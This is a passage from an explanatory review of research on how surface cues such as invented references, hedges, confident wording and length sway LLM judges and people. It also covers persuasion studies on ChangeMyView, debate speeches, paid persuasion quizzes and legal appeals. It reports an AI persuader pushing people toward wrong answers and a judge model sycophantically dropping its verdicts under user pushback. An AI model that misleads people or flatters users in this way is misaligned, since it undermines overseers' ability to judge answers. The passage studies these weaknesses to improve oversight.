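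Invented references were much more effective. When the wrong answers cited fictitious studies and institutions and used scholarly jargon, Gemma did no better than chance. Yin and colleagues did not report how the models did on the unaltered answers, so we can't tell exactly how many of these errors the references caused. But the test of confident wording also used TruthfulQA's questions about common falsehoods, and Gemma scored 42 points higher on it, so difficult questions alone are unlikely to explain the result.

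Wan and colleagues found that adding references to a web page did little to convince models. The newer test also removed all signs of authority from the right answer, which made the contrast starker, and gave the models no source text to read. A judge that can't check a claim may reasonably give some weight to a citation, unless it suspects the writer made it up. People face the same problem, and irrelevant links also raised their trust in AI answers.

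Warning the models about references raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. Asking a model to review its own verdict for bias helped less with this cue. In typical failures, the model identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still classified its verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

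These gains look much larger than those from warning models about persuasive explanations, which barely helped. But in this test, the wrong answer always had the references, so a model that took the warning as a reason to choose the answer without references would have scored 100% without checking any claims. A fairer test would also include right answers with genuine references, to see whether the warning makes the judge reject them.

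In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 18 models. They took pairs of answers that people had compared, and used a model to add a cue to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 | Four small models trained to judge by writing evaluations | Skywork-Reward-V2 (two versions) |
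|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11–31% | 24–74% | 13–16% |
| Formatting | 12–22% | 36–62% | 20–22% |
| Confident wording | 6–12% | 26–68% | 6–7% |
| References | 3–11% | 22–63% | about 4% |

Training a model to judge can evidently make it worse at ignoring surface cues, but it doesn't have to. The two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with only eight billion parameters each, were about as resistant to these cues as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to larger and better-curated training data. They also found that a judge's accuracy on unaltered answers was a poor predictor of its resistance. One reward model was as accurate as the better of the two Skywork models but lost twice as many correct verdicts when answers were altered, averaged over all the cues.

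References were the weakest of the four cues for the strong models here but the strongest in the test by Yin and colleagues. The questions may explain the difference, since a fake citation probably sways a judge more on a disputed fact than in an answer to a general request. The selection of test items may matter too. After adding the cues, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. This removed pairs where the rewriting had changed the content, but also pairs where the cue had misled Gemini, which would make the other judges look less susceptible than they are.

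Counting lost verdicts has the opposite fault, because some verdicts change for no particular reason. Across the study's 12 cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The cues clearly misled the older model, but much of the newer model's apparent susceptibility may be ordinary inconsistency. Bellibatlu describes the same difficulty in tests that reword the judge's instructions.

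None of these experiments included human judges. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, an earlier study by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues (2024), tested both humans and LLMs with fake references and rich formatting, and found both vulnerable to some degree.

### Confident and hesitant wording

If a model hedges more often when it is wrong, a hedge such as "I'm not sure" is evidence about the answer, and a judge without other information should take it into account. A hedge that appears equally often in right and wrong answers is only a surface cue, which a good judge should ignore.

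Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, made sure that hedges carried no information about whether an answer was right. They took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions, and had GPT-4o add a hedge or a booster to each. People had already marked the answers right or wrong. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right. The table shows how hedges affected judgments of GPT-4's answers, with d′ and c calculated from the published accuracies.

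| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain → hedged | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% | −0.48 | +1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% | −0.53 | +0.55 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% | −0.09 | −0.14 |

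Hedges mostly made judges less willing to accept any answer, the opposite of the effect of plausible explanations. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers that came with a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. Two judges also seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only 156 of these answers were wrong, so the changes in d′ are uncertain.

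Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. That holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o was far more sensitive to hedges than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a developer would have to test the particular judge they plan to use. The size of the effect also depends on which answers are judged. With Bing's answers, the share of correct answers accepted fell by 26 points instead of 47 for Llama-3-8B, and by 7 instead of 19 for GPT-4o.

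To compare models with people, Lee and colleagues had nine proficient English speakers judge 100 of the items, with three people judging each version. People also saw the reference answer. They were right 87.3% of the time with both plain answers and boosters, and 87.0% of the time with hedges. Lee and colleagues conclude that people judge by correctness and ignore the wording.

The human test is too small to show whether people react to hedges differently from the steadier models. Its results are given only as overall accuracy, in which the effects of rejecting more right answers and rejecting more wrong ones partly cancel out. Averaged over both chatbots' answers, hedges lowered Llama-3-70B's overall accuracy by only about 1 point. With some 300 human verdicts per version, the test could have missed a drop of 5 points among people. Given its results, though, people are very unlikely to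 react as strongly as GPT-4o, which lost about 10 points, or Llama-3-8B, which lost about 26.

The reference answer probably explains much of people's steadiness, since it turned the task into comparing two short answers. Llama-3-70B shows how much difference the task can make to one judge:

| Llama-3-70B's task | Plain answers | Hedge added to the right or stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a right answer, with a reference | 94.8% accepted | 91.8% accepted |
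| Choose between a right and a wrong answer, without a reference | 88.5% chose the right one | 72.0% chose the right one |
| Choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker model, without a reference | 58.6% chose the stronger model's | 22.8% chose the stronger model's |

In the last task, both answers could be right or both wrong, so the judge often had little besides wording to distinguish them. The hedge caused a 3-point drop when the judge could check the answer and a 36-point drop when the choice was mostly a matter of preference.

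Boosters, words that express confidence, did not make these models more likely to choose an answer. GPT-4o chose a plain correct answer 93.3% of the time when the wrong answer was also plain, and 95.1% of the time when the wrong answer had a booster. Most of the models preferred plain answers, followed by answers with boosters and then answers with hedges.

People without a reference answer responded differently to confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer requests in a default, cautious or assertive style. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves.

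| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers reported the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers reported the fewest. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages appear to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per style, so these fractions are rough.

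Hosking and colleagues also didn't hold correctness fixed, because they asked for whole new answers in each style. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. So they needed their own checks, and the gap between the two columns is better evidence than the crowdworkers' figures alone. But a long assertive answer may be harder to check, which would widen the gap even if tone had no effect.

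People's overall impression of an answer seems to influence how they search for errors. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with a different request, people marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68). People rated cautious answers lowest and assertive ones slightly higher than the default.

Both people and models, then, tend to mark down hesitant answers when choosing the better one. A developer who trains a model on either kind of preference may teach it to hide its doubts. People and models differ more clearly on boosters. An assertive tone slightly raised people's ratings, while boosters usually lowered the ratings given by the models that Lee and colleagues tested. However, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of a whole answer, while Lee and colleagues inserted a single phrase, which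 can read oddly in a simple factual statement.

More recent models seem to resist confident wording better, at least on questions they can answer. The three judges tested by Yin and colleagues chose the right answer 92% to 99% of the time when it was worded hesitantly and the wrong one assertively. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, which has been public for years, so the models may have known many of the answers. When they don't know the answer, confident wording could sway them as easily as it swayed Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

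Training judges to ignore all hedges would discard useful evidence when the hedges are honest. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that their wording matched the model's actual confidence. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence came closer to the model's. It would be better to train judges to ignore hedges when they have a reference answer and to weigh them by the writer's track record when they don't. Nobody has tested whether model judges benefit from honest hedges as people do.

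| Surface cue | Effect on people | Effect on models | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | People prefer it, and it raises their confidence | Most models prefer it, with large differences between models | Same answers for both in Wu and Aji, but with 2023 models, and the longer answers contained more |
| Bad grammar | Experts mind it less than major factual errors | GPT-4 and Claude 1 minded it more, unless GPT-4 judged accuracy alone | Same answers, 2023 models only |
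| Markdown | Little or no clear preference | Strong preference in most models when the content is the same, little effect on mathematics they can check | Same 30 pairs, but only two people |
| Invented or irrelevant references | They raise trust | They mislead some recent models on disputed facts | Mostly separate studies with different tasks |
| Boosters or an assertive tone | People report fewer errors without a reference answer, and a single booster has no visible effect with one | Boosters slightly lower most models' ratings | Same items only when the judge has a reference answer |
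| Hedges or a cautious tone | Lower quality ratings, closer scrutiny, and no visible effect with a reference answer | Most models reject more answers, from slightly more to far more | Same 100 items with a reference answer and nine people, separate studies otherwise |

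## Arguments that changed real people's minds

Experimenters can change one thing about an answer, such as adding a hedge, but real arguments differ in many ways at once, and their readers often have a view to defend. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, posters explain an opinion they hold and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes their mind, they answer it with the Greek letter delta and explain why, so the forum records which arguments succeed with such readers. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015.

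A delta shows that an argument persuaded someone, but not that the argument was right. Unlike the judges in most oversight experiments, the posters volunteered to have their views challenged, and nobody trained or paid them.

### Guessing which replies succeeded

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from this collection. The replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed "their" view.

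The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so these values mean the models matched the poster's verdict 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chen and colleagues classify the models as resistant, neutral or receptive. We can calculate d′ and c for one model of each type from the published error rates if we treat successful replies as the ones a model should accept.

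| Model | Successful replies accepted (H) | Unsuccessful replies accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.31 | −0.84 |

These models differ enormously in how readily they give way, but hardly at all in how well they tell successful replies from unsuccessful ones. (MiniMax's figures are less reliable, because it gave the same verdict in three repeated runs for only 58.5% of replies.)

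The instructions affected the verdicts as much as the choice of model did. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini's criterion moved from −0.84 to 0.83, and it gave the same verdict in both roles only 41% of the time. Someone using a model to estimate how many people an argument would persuade could get a high or low figure just by changing the prompt. The persona judges in the debate studies were similarly sensitive to their instructions.

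Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model did with the posters, with kappa between pairs ranging from 0.190 to 0.548. But these figures don't show that another person would have done better than the models. Hidey and McKeown (2018) found in *Persuasive Influence Detection* that a small neural network beat untrained people at predicting outcomes on the same forum. They describe the task as "personalized persuasion", which has no objective standard of what is convincing.

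Whether a reply succeeds depends partly on factors outside its text. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The models weren't given any information about timing. Chen and colleagues also point out that some replies labelled unsuccessful may have persuaded the poster after a further exchange.

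The text still contains more information than the models used. Hidey and McKeown's best network, a small 2018 model trained on the forum, picked the successful first reply from a pair 69% of the time. Choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone, but under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the accuracy of GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model, corresponds to only about 63% on pairs.

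### What successful replies had in common

Chen and colleagues then estimated how nine features of the posts and replies predicted people's verdicts and the models' verdicts. The table gives odds ratios for eight of them. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with persuasion, and a ratio below 1 means it was associated with resistance. A ratio of 1.46 would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to 59%, and a ratio of 1.07 would raise it to just under 52%. An asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically significant.

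| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists in the reply | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| Definitive words in the reply | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| New content in the reply | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99* | 1.16 |

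Longer replies and links were associated with persuasion for both people and models, as the experiments on length and citations would suggest. But on a forum, a longer reply usually contains more argument, and a link may lead to real evidence.

The paper's estimates of how much formatting sways models and people are almost the same, although its abstract names formatting among the cues that models favour and people don't. The model estimate, which pools verdicts from eight models on every reply, was statistically significant, while the human estimate narrowly missed the threshold. That difference in significance isn't evidence that lists sway models more than people.

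People and models differ most clearly on new content, where the two estimates have opposite signs and are both significant. Tan and colleagues had also found that using different words from the original post was the best predictor of success with people. Models seem to prefer replies that stay close to the post, much as the models tested by Wan and colleagues preferred web pages that included explicit statements of their relevance to the question. This could matter in a debate, where a good debater often has to raise something the judge hasn't considered. But the measure only counts shared vocabulary, so a reply that quotes the post before refuting it would score as less new than one that makes the same point without quoting.

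Chen and colleagues also report that models respond less than people to emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of the model judges. But there were only about 60 such replies, so the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%.

### Rating a speech instead of predicting a reader

Models match people better when the task is to rate an argument's quality. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, averaging about 600 words. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems from the time of GPT-2 produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side, and 23 models then rated the speeches on the same scale.

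Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Larger models generally came closer to the average human ranking, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did relatively poorly. But the stronger models tended to give lower scores than people did, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

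The ranking therefore carried over fairly well, but the size of the differences didn't. A developer who kept only the speeches rated 3 or higher would keep different ones depending on the judge. The choice of measure also affects which model looks like the best substitute for human raters. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with individual raters better than Llama-3.1-70B did, because its scores were spread more like theirs, but the larger model's ranking of the speeches was closer to people's.

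Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five of the best model judges, from different families, all rated these above the expert debaters' speeches. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so we don't know whether people would agree.

Models probably did better here than on ChangeMyView because averaging fifteen ratings removes much of what is peculiar to each rater, while a delta depends on one person's reaction. A model may approximate people's average opinion of an argument reasonably well but still predict poorly what one overseer will accept. This fits the COVID-19 debates, where GPT-4o was about as accurate as people but often disagreed with the individual it was standing in for.

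### Persuaders who were paid to succeed

Testing whether persuasion makes people more accurate requires questions with known answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

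This is very close to consultancy. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader, with a partly different set of questions and a separate group of people working alone. The table is calculated from the published accuracies. For people working alone, H and F are the rates at which they would have matched a randomly assigned persuader. The last column assumes that the persuader is right half the time.

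| Persuader | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first experiment) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0.00 | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 | 68.8% |
| None (second experiment) | 75.3% | 24.7% | 1.37 | 0.00 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 42.2% | 1.17 | −0.39 | 70.7% |

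(Liu and colleagues also report how often people complied with the persuader. These rates are higher for right answers, at 89% for Claude and 85% for people, but they also show that people went along with Claude more.)

Claude was more persuasive than the paid human persuaders. It made quiz takers more likely to accept whatever it argued for, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek seems to have made people's judgement somewhat worse. Both results resemble those for consultancy on questions of public fact and for one-sided explanations.

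Liu and colleagues link Claude's success to the conviction it expressed. Claude used extreme words, such as "absolutely" and "completely", more often than the human persuaders did, and these words were associated with greater compliance. Intensifiers such as "deeply" and hedges such as "maybe" did not predict compliance with either Claude or the human persuaders.

Extreme words account for only about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead in compliance when all the language features are analyzed together. DeepSeek used them even more than Claude did but was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues caution that these words may stand in for something else in the models' writing. Claude's messages averaged 70 words and people's only 14, so they differed in many other ways.

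People also learned to be wary of Claude. At first they complied with Claude more often than with human persuaders, by about 13 points, but the gap shrank by about one point with each question. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders showed no similar fall. In most experiments, a model judge sees each item afresh, so it cannot learn that an adviser is unreliable. Researchers who want a model to stand in for a long-term overseer may need to let it see the adviser's record.

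### Model judges and skilled advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far the quality of an advocate affects model judges. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so there was no uncontroversial answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model judges decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. (The 20 include some models tested at two levels of reasoning.)

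The researchers randomly assigned advocates to sides, so each should win about half the time if skill makes no difference. But the more successful advocate in each pairing won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this influence is legitimate, since a better advocate may make a better legal point. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments from the real case and set it against the same model without them, the better-informed version won more often with all four judges tested. The advantage was usually small, so style may matter too.

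A judge can resist skilled advocates and still be a poor judge. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by who wrote the arguments, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, compared with only 11% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro judges. When it saw only an argument against its first verdict, it abandoned that verdict 82% of the time. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so the two sides' arguments cancelled out when it saw both.

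How an argument reaches the judge can matter as much as its content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% to 18% of the time when a fresh prompt included only an argument for the other side. When the same argument came as a user's reply to the model's own verdict, the model changed that verdict 55% to 66% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was harder to persuade once it could see its earlier verdict.

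Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge, but no people decided the cases themselves. Both graduates chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, which agrees with the model judges. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.116. That kappa is within the range for agreement between models and the ChangeMyView posters. The tasks differ, but since two people can agree this little, slight agreement between a model and a person isn't enough to show that models judge arguments in an inhuman way.

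### Does confident wording sway people or models?

The evidence on confident wording seems contradictory. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, hedges swayed most of the model judges but had no visible effect on people. On ChangeMyView, definitive words correlated with persuasion for people but not for models.

Much of the conflict disappears if we don't assume that boosters have the opposite effect of hedges. In the benchmark, adding a booster to a right answer made all five models 2 to 10 points less likely to choose it over a plain wrong one. This is consistent with the forum results, where definitive words brought no clear benefit with models. Hedges on the forum predicted persuasion for neither people nor models. This may be because a count of hedging words in a long argument shows little about whether the writer doubts the main point, whereas the benchmark put the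 hedge on an answer's main claim.

The human results differ partly because people in the benchmark had a reference answer, while the forum posters, like the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, had none. But a missing reference answer can't explain the models' results. Lacking one made models in the benchmark more sensitive to hedges, so hedges should have mattered to them on the forum too.

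Something other than confidence may explain the forum result. Chen and colleagues counted words such as "nothing" and "anyone" along with "certainly". They also compared existing replies instead of changing the wording, so the people who wrote definitively may have known more about the subject. Tan and colleagues decline to claim that any of their patterns are causal, and they found that overly intense replies did worse.

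The difference to be explained is also small. With about 6,000 replies, the human odds ratio of 1.07 is uncertain by roughly 5% in either direction, so the true figure could be as low as 1.01, the estimate for models.

Finally, the benchmark asked models to decide whether an answer was right, while the forum task asked them to imagine someone with an opinion and decide whether that person would give it up. When Chen and colleagues changed the role from poster to observer, the models' estimates moved closer to the human ones for most of the features on which they had differed. A cue's influence on a model in one role may therefore be a poor guide to its influence in another.

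The two sets of results are compatible if hedges can lower an answer's score from a model judge, boosters raise it little, and people give some credit for confident wording when they have nothing to check the answer against. The claim about people is the least certain. Researchers could test it by adding the same hedges and boosters to right and wrong answers, then showing them to both people and models without reference answers.
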